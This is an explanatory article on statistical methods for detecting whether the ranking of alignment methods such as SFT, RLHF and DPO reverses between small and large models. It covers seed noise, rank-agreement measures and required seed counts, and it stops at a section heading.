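# Statistical design for detecting rank reversals between alignment methods across model sizes

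## What is a rank reversal between alignment methods?

A rank reversal is a change in the true order of two alignment methods as models grow, so that the better method at a small size is the worse one at a larger size. An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend, for example by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers of large language models usually cannot afford to try every method on the largest model they plan to build, so they compare methods on small models and use the best one on the large model. This practice fails if a rank reversal occurs between the small size and the target size, which is the size for which the decision is made.

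An early case comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer, to a series of seven language models. The group had introduced the series a few months earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The models have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not counting the table that turns words into vectors.

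Bai and colleagues tested whether alignment training damages a model's other abilities. They compared RLHF models with their raw counterparts on average accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. In zero-shot testing, where the prompt contains no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average of the small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. The effect changed from a loss to a gain at about 10 billion parameters, and they call the loss in smaller models an "alignment tax". In a footnote, they warn that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions if researchers naively extrapolate from it.

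One of the two "methods" in this case is simply to leave the pretrained model alone. The same question arises between two actual training procedures, and five of these come up repeatedly:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
- RLHF, in the standard recipe that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, starts from an SFT model, fits a separate reward model to human choices between answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely.
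- Direct preference optimization (DPO), the subject of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, judging each answer's probability against a frozen reference model.
- SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in *SimPO* (2024), also trains on such pairs, but it drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log probability per token, and asks the preferred answer to win by a set amount.
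- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and judges each one against the group, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, removes the need for a second large "critic" model to supply the baseline.

### A model of the score

A run is one complete training of one model by one method. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the training data, so two runs that differ only in seed produce two slightly different models. The prompt is the text the model receives at test time, including the instructions, the format and any worked examples. The score is the finished model's numerical result on a test, most often the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Scale is the number of parameters in the model. The gap is the score of method A minus the score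 of method B at one scale.

Any single score is then a sum of five parts:

score = method effect + size effect + method-by-size interaction + seed noise + prompt and question noise

The size effect is the average true score of the competing methods at that size. The method effect is how far a method lies above or below that average, on average across all the sizes in the study. The interaction is the difference between a method's true score at one size and the sum of those two effects. The remaining parts are noise because they would change with a different seed, prompt wording or draw of questions.

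Subtracting B's score from A's at the same size removes the size effect and leaves the difference between the method effects, plus the difference between the interactions at that size, plus noise. If there is no interaction, the true gap is the same at every size, so the order cannot reverse. The following invented scores, in percent and without noise, show the possibilities.

| Case | A, small size | B, small size | Gap | A, target size | B, target size | Gap |
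|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays constant | 40 | 36 | +4 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| Gap shrinks | 40 | 36 | +4 | 70 | 69 | +1 |
| Gap changes sign | 40 | 36 | +4 | 70 | 73 | −3 |

Both methods improve by at least 30 percentage points in every row, but this doesn't affect which one to choose. The shrinking gap and the gap that changes sign both involve an interaction, but only the change of sign is a crossover interaction, or rank reversal.

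In the bottom row, the score model has size effects of 38 and 71.5 and method effects of +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The interaction adds 1.75 to A and takes 1.75 from B at the small size, and does the opposite at the target size. The gap, A minus B, is therefore 0.5 + 3.5 = +4 at the small size and 0.5 − 3.5 = −3 at the target size. With two methods and two sizes, the order reverses exactly when half the change in the gap is larger than the average gap, ignoring signs. In the middle row, half the change is 1.5 and the average gap is 2.5, so A stays ahead. Averaging the bottom row over both sizes would give A a lead of half a point, which doesn't match the gap at either size.

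The results of Bai and colleagues roughly match all three rows. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models' answers to those of "context-distilled" models (trained to act as if a helpful-assistant prompt always came first) by a roughly constant margin across sizes. On the knowledge and reasoning tests with worked examples in the prompt, the RLHF models scored lower at small sizes but tied at 13B and 52B. Without worked examples, they scored lower at small sizes and higher at large ones. Whether a reversal occurs thus depends on the score as well as the two methods, so a claim that "RLHF hurts small models" is incomplete unless it names the score.

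### Three explanations of an observed reversal

Researchers never see true scores, only measured ones. In an observed reversal, the measured gap between two methods has one sign at the small size and the other sign at the target size. The true order may have changed, in which case the small-scale comparison pointed to the wrong method, but the reversal may also have two other causes.

One possible cause of an apparent reversal is noise in the evaluations. Lambert reports how much scores varied when the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, repeatedly evaluated the same finished models. The typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference between two independent evaluations has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points on GPQA and 0.3 on MMLU. If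 one model is truly one point better than another, a single evaluation of each could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order on GPQA, but would rarely do so on MMLU.

These figures cover only testing noise, which Lambert distinguishes from training noise. Repeated tests of the same model average out testing noise, but only more training runs with new seeds reveal training noise. Lambert also reports that training teams run several seeds on their best settings to find the strongest model. This is sensible for building a product, but a method's published score may then come from its luckiest run.

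The other cause is that something besides size differed between the two comparisons, such as the care taken in tuning, the training technique, the prompt format or the scoring rule. For example, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a reversal among SFT, DPO and SimPO in which the 7B models received a lighter form of fine-tuning than the smaller models in the main comparison. Such a difference cancels out of the gap if it affects both methods equally, but otherwise it enters the interaction term and can't be distinguished from an effect of size. Extra seeds only measure the misleading gap more precisely, and statistical tests for a crossover guard only against noise.

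Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the 2022 case. In separate runs, Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models they had first fine-tuned on Python code, and on a programming test they again found losses at small sizes and gains at large ones.

Unequal conditions are harder to dismiss, and the paper itself supplies several candidates:

- Almost all of the human feedback concerned answers written by 52B models. The preference model, which supplied the reward, had therefore seen few answers like those a much smaller model writes.
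- Smaller models were harder to train stably with reinforcement learning, and the 3B code model dropped out of the programming comparison for this reason.
- The multiple-choice format tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

Under the score model, the question format matters to the reversal only if it affected RLHF models and raw models differently. The mismatched feedback and unstable training are more serious concerns because they affected only the RLHF models, and so bear directly on the gap. Small models might have lost less performance from RLHF if the feedback had been on their own answers. The result therefore seems fairly reliable as a description of one recipe at seven sizes, but less reliable as evidence that size itself caused the change.

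### Why small models alone cannot settle the order

Suppose a researcher has dealt with noise and unequal conditions, and method A leads at every small size. It is tempting to conclude that A will lead at the target size too. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a useful way to see what is missing. They borrow four types of validity from the social sciences, which translate to the present problem as follows:

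- Statistical validity: is the measured gap close to the true gap, given a limited number of runs and questions?
- Internal validity: did the choice of method cause the gap, or did something else that differed between the runs?
- External validity: does the gap found at the small size also hold at the target size?
- Construct validity: do the training procedure and the score stand for what the researcher actually wants to know?

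Experiments on small models can meet most of these validity requirements. Enough runs secure statistical validity, and a controlled comparison secures internal validity. Construct validity is typically no worse than at the target size, because the researcher applies the same method and the same test. The exception is external validity, which König and colleagues define as a change in training having the same effect under the cheap recipe as under the recipe of interest. Choosing the better method requires only that the gap between methods keep its sign. But even this weaker condition concerns the target size, where small-model runs provide no observations. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models cannot establish by themselves whether results carry across scale, and that researchers have to check with additional experiments on larger models.

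Testing several small sizes and extending the trend can still give the wrong answer for a larger model. In the 2022 series, the five smallest models span a 200-fold range, from 13 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but all of them are smaller than the size at which the tax became a gain. A researcher who tested only those five would have covered more sizes than most studies do and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the 13B model.

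The ranking can also reverse without a sudden break in the trend. Suppose method A's true lead over method B is 5 − 0.5√N percentage points, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The lead is about 4.6 points at 0.5B and 4.3 at 2B, a change small enough to be hidden by the noise in many benchmarks. It reaches zero at 100B, and method B is better at larger sizes. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a related result about the effort needed to keep a model at a fixed level of safety. If that effort is a sum of several components, each growing as a different power of model size, then a growth rate fitted to small models is too low for large ones, because the fastest-growing component contributes little at first and dominates later. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, and König and colleagues point out that models below that size cannot be used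 to study them.

Small experiments can still be informative. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models that used 1,000 times less compute. Such successes are most common for pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), while predictions of benchmark scores have a mixed record. König and colleagues also acknowledge that a field can learn over time which extrapolations are safe.

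For alignment, the reported trends with model size are mixed so far. Canale's survey of these trends finds that larger models tend to be more sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear) but better calibrated (their confidence matches their accuracy more closely). One study of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, found no relation to size within model families from 7B to 70B. Most of the comparisons in the survey cover two to five sizes from a single family.

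## How is agreement between rankings at two model sizes measured?

A study that trains several alignment methods at two model sizes produces two rankings of the same methods. Researchers usually use Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho or decision accuracy to summarize how well the rankings agree. None of these measures how much performance is lost by a wrong choice, so a developer who has to pick one method also needs the selection loss, which is the performance given up at the target size by picking the small-size winner. The following invented scores, in percent, illustrate all four measures.

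| Method | Score, small size | Rank | Score, target size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 1 | 70 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 74 | 1 |
| C | 47 | 3 | 71 | 2 |
| D | 45 | 4 | 66 | 4 |
| E | 41 | 5 | 63 | 5 |

### Tau, decision accuracy and rho

Kendall's tau compares the methods two at a time. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five methods give ten. A pair is concordant if the same method wins at both sizes and discordant if the winner changes. Then

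tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the example, A beats B and C at the small size and loses to both at the target size. The other eight pairs keep their order, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Decision accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, here 8/10 or 80%. It answers a practical question: if a developer compared two of these methods at the small size and trusted the result, how often would the choice be right? Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so tau = 2 × decision accuracy − 1, or

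decision accuracy = (tau + 1)/2

Decision accuracy and tau therefore give the same information on different scales. A decision accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0, the average result of random guessing.

The exact relation between decision accuracy and tau does not hold when methods tie, and two methods can easily get the same number right on a test of 200 questions. A pair that ties at the small size counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement in tau. If decision accuracy treats such a pair as a failure, it is lower than (tau + 1)/2 by half the share of tied pairs.

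Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it equals

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. In the example, A moves two places, B and C move one each, and D and E stay put. The squares sum to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Because of the squaring, rho reacts more strongly when one method moves a long way. If A had swapped with B and D with E, there would still be two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.6, but rho would be 0.8. A rho from one study and a tau from another are therefore not directly comparable.

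### The cost of picking the small-size winner

The selection loss is the best score at the target size minus the target-size score of the method that won at the small size. In the example it is 74 − 70 = 4 points. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a more general form, "top-k decision regret", alongside rho. They suppose that a team takes the k best candidates from the small size, trains them all at the target size and keeps the best. For k = 1 this is the selection loss. For k = 2 the team in the example would train both A and B, find that B is better and lose nothing, but it would need a second large training run.

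High agreement doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose the small-size scores stay as they are and the target-size scores take one of two other forms:

| Target-size scores of A, B, C, D, E | Tau | Rho | Decision accuracy | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 78, 69, 66, 63 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 90% | 8 points |
| 74, 63, 66, 69, 71 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 40% | 0 points |

In the upper row, only the top two methods swap places, but B ends up far ahead. In the lower row, A stays first while the other four methods completely reverse their order. A developer who needs only one method would be better off with the small models in the lower row, even though they predict the overall ranking poorly.

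Noise makes the measured selection loss too large on average, because the measured loss can never be negative and the method with the top measured score at the target size tends to have had a lucky run. Fresh runs of the two methods being compared give an unbiased estimate of the gap between them.

### How little five methods can show

With five methods, a tau of 0.6 or even 0.8 can arise by chance, and the standard check for this is a permutation test. If the ranking at the target size were unrelated to the ranking at the small size, all 120 possible orders of the methods would be equally likely. The one-sided p-value is the share of those orders that agree with the small-size ranking at least as well as the observed order does.

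| Observed tau | Orders with at least this tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 120 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 5 of 120 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 14 of 120 | 0.117 |

With five methods, two rankings pass the usual 0.05 threshold only if they match perfectly or differ by a single swap between neighbors. The example, with its decision accuracy of 80%, doesn't pass. With four methods, only a perfect match passes, with a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. With three, such as SFT, DPO and SimPO, no result could pass, because even a perfect match has a p-value of 1/6. Comparing more methods helps a great deal, because the standard deviation of tau for unrelated rankings falls from 0.41 with five methods to 0.14 with 25.

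The permutation test checks whether the two rankings are unrelated, but a developer worried about a rank reversal needs to know whether the true order changed. Even a very small p-value does not rule out a reversal. In the upper row of the table of alternative scores, tau is 0.8 and the test rejects the hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated, yet the best method may have changed, with a loss of 8 points. A tau of 0.4 has a p-value of 0.24, so the test does not reject that hypothesis, but this is not evidence of a reversal. The true orders could be identical, and noise could have shuffled a few methods with similar scores.

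Testing for a change in the true order requires first assuming that the order is the same at both sizes, then calculating how far noise alone would pull tau below 1.

### Why noise pulls agreement toward zero

Suppose five methods have exactly the same true order at both sizes, and at each size noise independently puts any given pair in the wrong order one time in ten. A pair then agrees across sizes if both measurements are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The expected decision accuracy is 82% and the expected tau is 0.64, although no reversal has taken place. More generally, if noise flips each pair with probability e₁ at the small size and e₂ at the target size,

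expected tau = true tau × (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

If both probabilities are below one half, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so noise weakens both agreement between similar rankings and disagreement between opposite ones.

This formula is a simplification, because noise flips close pairs more often than distant ones. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, give a more general result. They prove that tau shrinks toward zero if the errors are independent of the true values and of each other, and if the relationship between the true values is regular enough. For a positive relationship, this means that a higher value on one measure must make high values on the other more likely throughout the range, and the differences between units must follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. They found no such simple conditions for rho, but their simulations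 show the same effect. With a true rho of about 0.485 and errors with half the variance of the true values, the measured rho was too low by about a third. The shortfall was about the same with 100, 300 or 1,000 units. By the same logic, adding methods to a study makes tau less variable but doesn't remove the shrinkage, which comes from the noise in each method's score.

The requirement that errors at the two model sizes be independent is easy to overlook. If a researcher uses the same test questions at both sizes, and those questions happen to favor method A, the error has the same sign at both sizes and can inflate the agreement between the rankings. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) illustrates the size of this effect in a different setting, the correlation between two measures of how hard training examples are. In its simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 between the two measures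 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15.

### The noise ceiling

Repeated runs at one size show how much agreement noise allows. Two rankings of the same methods at the same size share one true order, so any disagreement between them comes from noise. A researcher could train each method with six seeds at the target size, split the runs into two groups of three, rank the methods by average score in each group, and compute tau or rho between the two rankings. Averaging the result over all such splits gives a noise ceiling for rankings based on three runs. If agreement between the small size and the target size is close to this ceiling, there is little sign of a reversal, but if it is well below, noise is a less likely explanation.

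The ceiling depends on the number of runs, so a fair comparison has to match that number. Li and Ni describe the standard conversion. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between units (here, methods) that would reappear if one trained again with new seeds. If one run has reliability R₁, the average of K runs has reliability

R_K = K × R₁ / (1 + (K − 1) × R₁)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. A single-run reliability of 0.6, for example, rises to 0.82 for an average of three runs. When the two sizes have different reliabilities, the ceiling for the correlation between them is the square root of their product. Suppose single runs have a reliability of 0.6 at both sizes, and a study trains one run per method at the small size and three at the target size. The ceiling is then √(0.6 × 0.82), or about 0.70. A measured correlation of 0.70 would be what one expects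 from true scores that match perfectly. These formulas apply to ordinary correlations between scores and are only approximate for correlations between ranks.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines which problems a language model gets better at through reinforcement learning, using 5 independent runs in one case and 8 in another. Splitting the runs into halves, correlating the halves across problems and applying the Spearman–Brown formula gives ceilings of 0.89 and 0.90, so independent runs largely agree on which problems improve. The units there are 156 and 249 problems, but a study of alignment methods rarely has more than a handful of units.

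In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed estimating the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the ceiling that unreliability sets. Li and Ni show that this correction can fail badly when reliability is low. They applied it to real data with two seeds and about 500 training examples in each of 100 image categories. In 70 categories the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. This happens because an estimated reliability can be close to zero by chance, which makes the ceiling tiny and the corrected correlation enormous. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error of the correction is infinite even if separate seeds are used to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities.

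One proposed rule is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by cautious upper bounds. In simulations with 500 units and a low reliability, this rule more than halved the error of the uncorrected correlation. With 20 units, it made no correction in 94% of runs. For five methods, it seems better to report the measured agreement next to the ceiling, without dividing.

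### DataDecide

The most detailed evidence on how often results from small models identify the right winner comes from a study of pretraining data, not alignment methods. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which of two text collections will produce the better large model. They built 25 "data recipes" from well-known collections by mixing sources, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. They then pretrained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 3 seeds each, or 1,050 models in total. They set the training length at about 100 tokens per parameter for every size. They completed all three runs at the target size of 1B, but stopped the second and third runs early at smaller sizes to save compute.

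Magnusson and colleagues measured decision accuracy, the share of the 300 possible pairs of recipes for which ranking by small-model scores gives the true winner. They defined the true winner as the recipe with the higher average over the three 1B runs on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150M models gave the right winner in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.6 and leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. With 25 recipes, a tau of 0.6 is about four standard deviations above the average for unrelated rankings, so the 150M models are clearly informative. Training one takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B model. Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the small models.

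A scaling law fits a curve to results at several sizes and extends it to larger ones, so it could in principle predict a reversal that a ranking at one size would miss. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions. The basic one predicts the model's error on the benchmark text from compute, and then accuracy from that error. None of the eight led to better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

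One likely reason is the size of the prediction errors. Even when fitted to every size below 1B, the basic version missed the 1B accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. An error of this size can put two similar recipes in the wrong order, unless the curve misses both by a similar amount.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, then extrapolates the ability. After a one-time calibration on existing models, this method needed only 50 questions per benchmark to match or exceed the decision accuracy of traditional approaches.

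Magnusson and colleagues can't say how many of the 20% of wrong decisions were true reversals. They argue that the high success rate of predictions from a single size implies relatively few crossovers, but they also note that the measured trends cross often and that true crossovers are hard to tell from noise. The noise is considerable, since the standard deviation between 1B runs reached 2 percentage points on most benchmarks for some recipes. Because DataDecide includes three full runs of every recipe at 1B, one could rank the recipes by one run and compare the result with the other two. Decision accuracy in that comparison would indicate how much of the 20% could be due to noise at the target size.

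The average also hides large differences among benchmarks. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable decisions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decisions were little better than chance until they were based on partly trained 1B models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that decisions based on 150M models are correct for 93% of pairs on ARC Easy but only 55% on SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations.

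Magnusson and colleagues trace these differences partly to how much scores vary between seeds and how widely they spread across recipes. MMLU is predictable because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC Easy because its scores differ widely across recipes. The same two quantities determine reliability, so low decision accuracy on a benchmark may be due more to unreliable scores, which limit the agreement that can be measured, than to frequent reversals.

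Scoring the small models with a continuous metric instead of accuracy improved decisions on several benchmarks. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, whereas a continuous metric, such as the average probability of the correct answer, also registers small improvements. With continuous metrics for the small models, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks when the 1B models were scored by accuracy. This took 0.01% of the target compute, roughly the compute needed to train a 10M model. On the programming benchmarks, accuracy at small sizes had given almost no information. Decision accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance unless the 1B models were also scored by the continuous metric. As the small models approached the target compute, accuracy tended to give better decisions than the probability of the correct answer.

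The 80% figure may not hold for alignment methods. The 25 recipes include both lightly and heavily filtered text, and such wide differences are easier to rank than the differences between a few training procedures applied to the same pretrained model. The target models also have only 1B parameters, and the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are weak evidence of whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests. A study of alignment methods can still use the same design, with many candidates, several complete runs at the target size, and a count of the correct decisions.

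## How often do random training seeds reverse an order by chance?

Two methods trained only once per model size will often appear to swap ranks even if their true order never changes. How often depends on the true gap between their scores and on the run-to-run standard deviation, which is the spread of scores among training runs that differ only in seed. If method A is truly 1 percentage point better at both sizes and the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, the order will appear to reverse about 43% of the time with one run per method at each size.

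### Calculating the chance

Suppose a researcher trains each method with n seeds at a given size and averages the scores. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, the average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is twice as large:

standard error of the gap = σ√(2/n)

The measured order is wrong when noise pulls the gap below zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of this is

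p = Φ(−true gap / standard error of the gap)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An observed reversal occurs when the order is wrong at exactly one of the two sizes, since two wrong orders agree with each other. With independent noise at the two sizes,

chance of an observed reversal = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

In the example with one seed, the standard error is 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 points, so p = Φ(−0.47) = 0.319 at each size. The chance of an observed reversal is 2 × 0.319 × 0.681, or 43%. The table repeats the calculation for more seeds. Its last column gives the chance that four model sizes do not all show the same order, which is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

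| Seeds per method and size | Standard error of the gap | Wrong order at one size | Observed reversal, two sizes | Order not the same at all four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 points | 32% | 43% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.22 points | 21% | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.95 points | 15% | 25% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.67 points | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.47 points | 2% | 3% | 7% |

If we plot two methods at four sizes, with one run per method at each size, the lines will therefore usually cross somewhere, even if A is truly 1 point better at every size. If the true gap is zero, the chance of observing a reversal between two sizes is 50%, no matter how many seeds the study uses.

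Extra seeds at the small size can't make up for too few at the target size. With five seeds per method at the small size and one at the target size, the chance of a false reversal is 37%. With unlimited seeds at the small size, it is still 32%, because the single comparison at the target size gives the wrong order that often by itself.

By the same figures, an observed reversal is weak evidence of a true one when a study uses few seeds. Suppose that in a true reversal, A goes from 1 point ahead of B to 1 point behind. With one seed, a study would observe a reversal 57% of the time if the order truly reversed and 43% of the time if it stayed constant. Observing one should therefore raise the odds of a true reversal by a factor of only 1.3. The factor is 3 with five seeds and about 28 with twenty.

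### How large is seed noise in practice?

Published estimates of σ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning range from a few tenths of a point to tens of points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report one of the larger estimates in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and spent weeks comparing data selections, text collections and training schedules before retraining one configuration of a 35B model with different seeds. The seed set the initial adapter weights and the order of the data. Everything else stayed fixed, including the test questions, and the model always gave its most likely answer.

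The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. Part of the drop in the 68.7% run came from formatting, because the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The length of the model's reasoning barely changed between seeds, so the amount of seed noise depends on which score is measured as well as on the training method.

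How often seeds reverse an order also depends on the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems to train partly trained checkpoints (saved states) of the 7B model OLMo 2. Eight runs with rewards assigned by coin toss started from the same checkpoint, which scored 13.5%, and ended with scores from 2.5% to 77.5%. Four runs that rewarded correct answers all ended between 98.5% and 100%.

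But rewarding correct answers did not always make the outcome stable. Four runs with correct rewards that started from an earlier checkpoint ended at 66.5%, 72.5%, 1.5% and 57.0%. Noise seems to be especially large when a model is only just able to learn a task. If so, a σ measured at one model size may be badly wrong for another.

Other studies found much less noise. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems with three rewards, which differed in the input sizes of the tests a program had to pass. They ran each reward with three seeds at 7B and at 32B. The standard deviation across seeds of the share of problems solved at the first attempt was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most about 0.5 at 32B. At 7B, the three rewards kept the same order in every seed.

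At 32B, models trained with the loosest and strictest rewards solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.7% and 61.6%, so their order on that measure means little. But on hard problems, programs exceeded the time or memory limit 17.3% of the time under the loosest reward and 8.7% under the strictest, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points. This difference was consistent across seeds at both model sizes. The rate of exceeding limits was noisier than the share of problems solved, but the gap between the two rewards was far larger.

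*SD-Search* (2026) reports a similar contrast for 3B models that answer questions using a search engine. Over five seeds, its method averaged 42.8% and a competing reinforcement learning method averaged 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The SD-Search method scored higher in every seed. A third method, based on supervised fine-tuning, averaged 42.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

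*WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, found a range of only 0.4 to 0.9 points across three runs of GRPO. The seed controlled the choice of 8,000 training prompts, their order, and the sampling of answers during training. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a 4B model in several subjects, reports larger variation, with standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points but as high as 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on code.

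Applying the formula to some of these gaps and standard deviations gives the chance that two independent comparisons, each with one seed per method, would give opposite orders. The calculation assumes that the measured values are the true ones.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard deviations | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B, time or memory failures | 8.6 points | 1.3 and 0.9 | below 0.1% |
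| *SD-Search* and the rival reinforcement learning method | 2.4 points | 0.8 and 0.8 | 3% |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, largest effect in their seed calculation | 6.3 points | 4.4 for both | 26% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B, problems solved | 0.1 points | 0.5 and 0.2 | 49% |
| *SD-Search* and the supervised method | 0.1 points | 0.8 and 0.7 | 50% |

A 2.4-point gap in one study is less likely to be reversed by random seeds than a 6.3-point gap in another. Any general rule such as "ignore differences below 2 points" would therefore be too strict for some experiments and too lenient for others.

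Researchers who run many seeds can count wrong orders directly. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a version of GRPO that trains on the problems a model is predicted to solve about half the time. On a 0.6B model, it beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 points over 54 seeds, but was ahead in only 42. A single seed would have failed to show the better method ahead 22% of the time, and two single-seed comparisons would disagree with each other about 35% of the time.

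The normal formula, with the spread calculated from the study's confidence interval, predicts a somewhat lower failure rate for one seed, about 15%. With 54 seeds, the difference between 15% and 22% could easily be chance. The formula is less reliable when runs split into a successful cluster and a failed one, as they may have in the Greek study.

### How many seeds does a comparison need?

Getting the order right is a weaker requirement than showing that a gap is real. For the latter, the measured gap must usually be large enough to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is zero. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap D must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. In general,

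D = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

where z_α/2 is set by the significance level and z_β by the desired power, the chance of detecting a gap that exists. Solving for n gives the number of seeds per method at one model size:

n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / D²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula with a σ of about 5 points, measured in Verma's own runs. Detecting a gain of 5 points then requires 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires about 99. The last figure is 2 × 25 × 7.85 / 4 = 98.1, rounded up, where (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds needed because D is squared.

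For the earlier example, with a gap of 1 point and a σ of 1.5, the formula gives 36 seeds per method at each size. Twenty seeds reduce the chance of a false reversal to 3%, but a test would detect a significant gap at a given size only 56% of the time. With a σ of 0.5 points, close to what Zheng and colleagues found at 32B, the formula gives four seeds. The formula assumes σ is known, so a test that has to estimate σ from so few runs needs one or two more.

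The compute needed for this many seeds depends heavily on model size. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one training run took about 600 GPU-hours at 7B and about 11,000 at 32B. Comparing two methods with 36 seeds each at 32B would take roughly 800,000 GPU-hours. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. They didn't have the resources for either.

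Reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that runs with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of runs in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. A less noisy procedure isn't necessarily better, though. Verma had also claimed from one seed that the 4-bit format did not reduce quality, and retracted this after checking it against the seed budget.

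Detecting a large gap between methods takes few seeds. Singh and colleagues also tested a reward that gives credit for intermediate steps by sampling many continuations from each one. With the same number of generated tokens, this reward ended 14.3 points behind ordinary GRPO. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, from five seeds, was 12.7 to 16.0 points.

### Error bars that leave out the seeds

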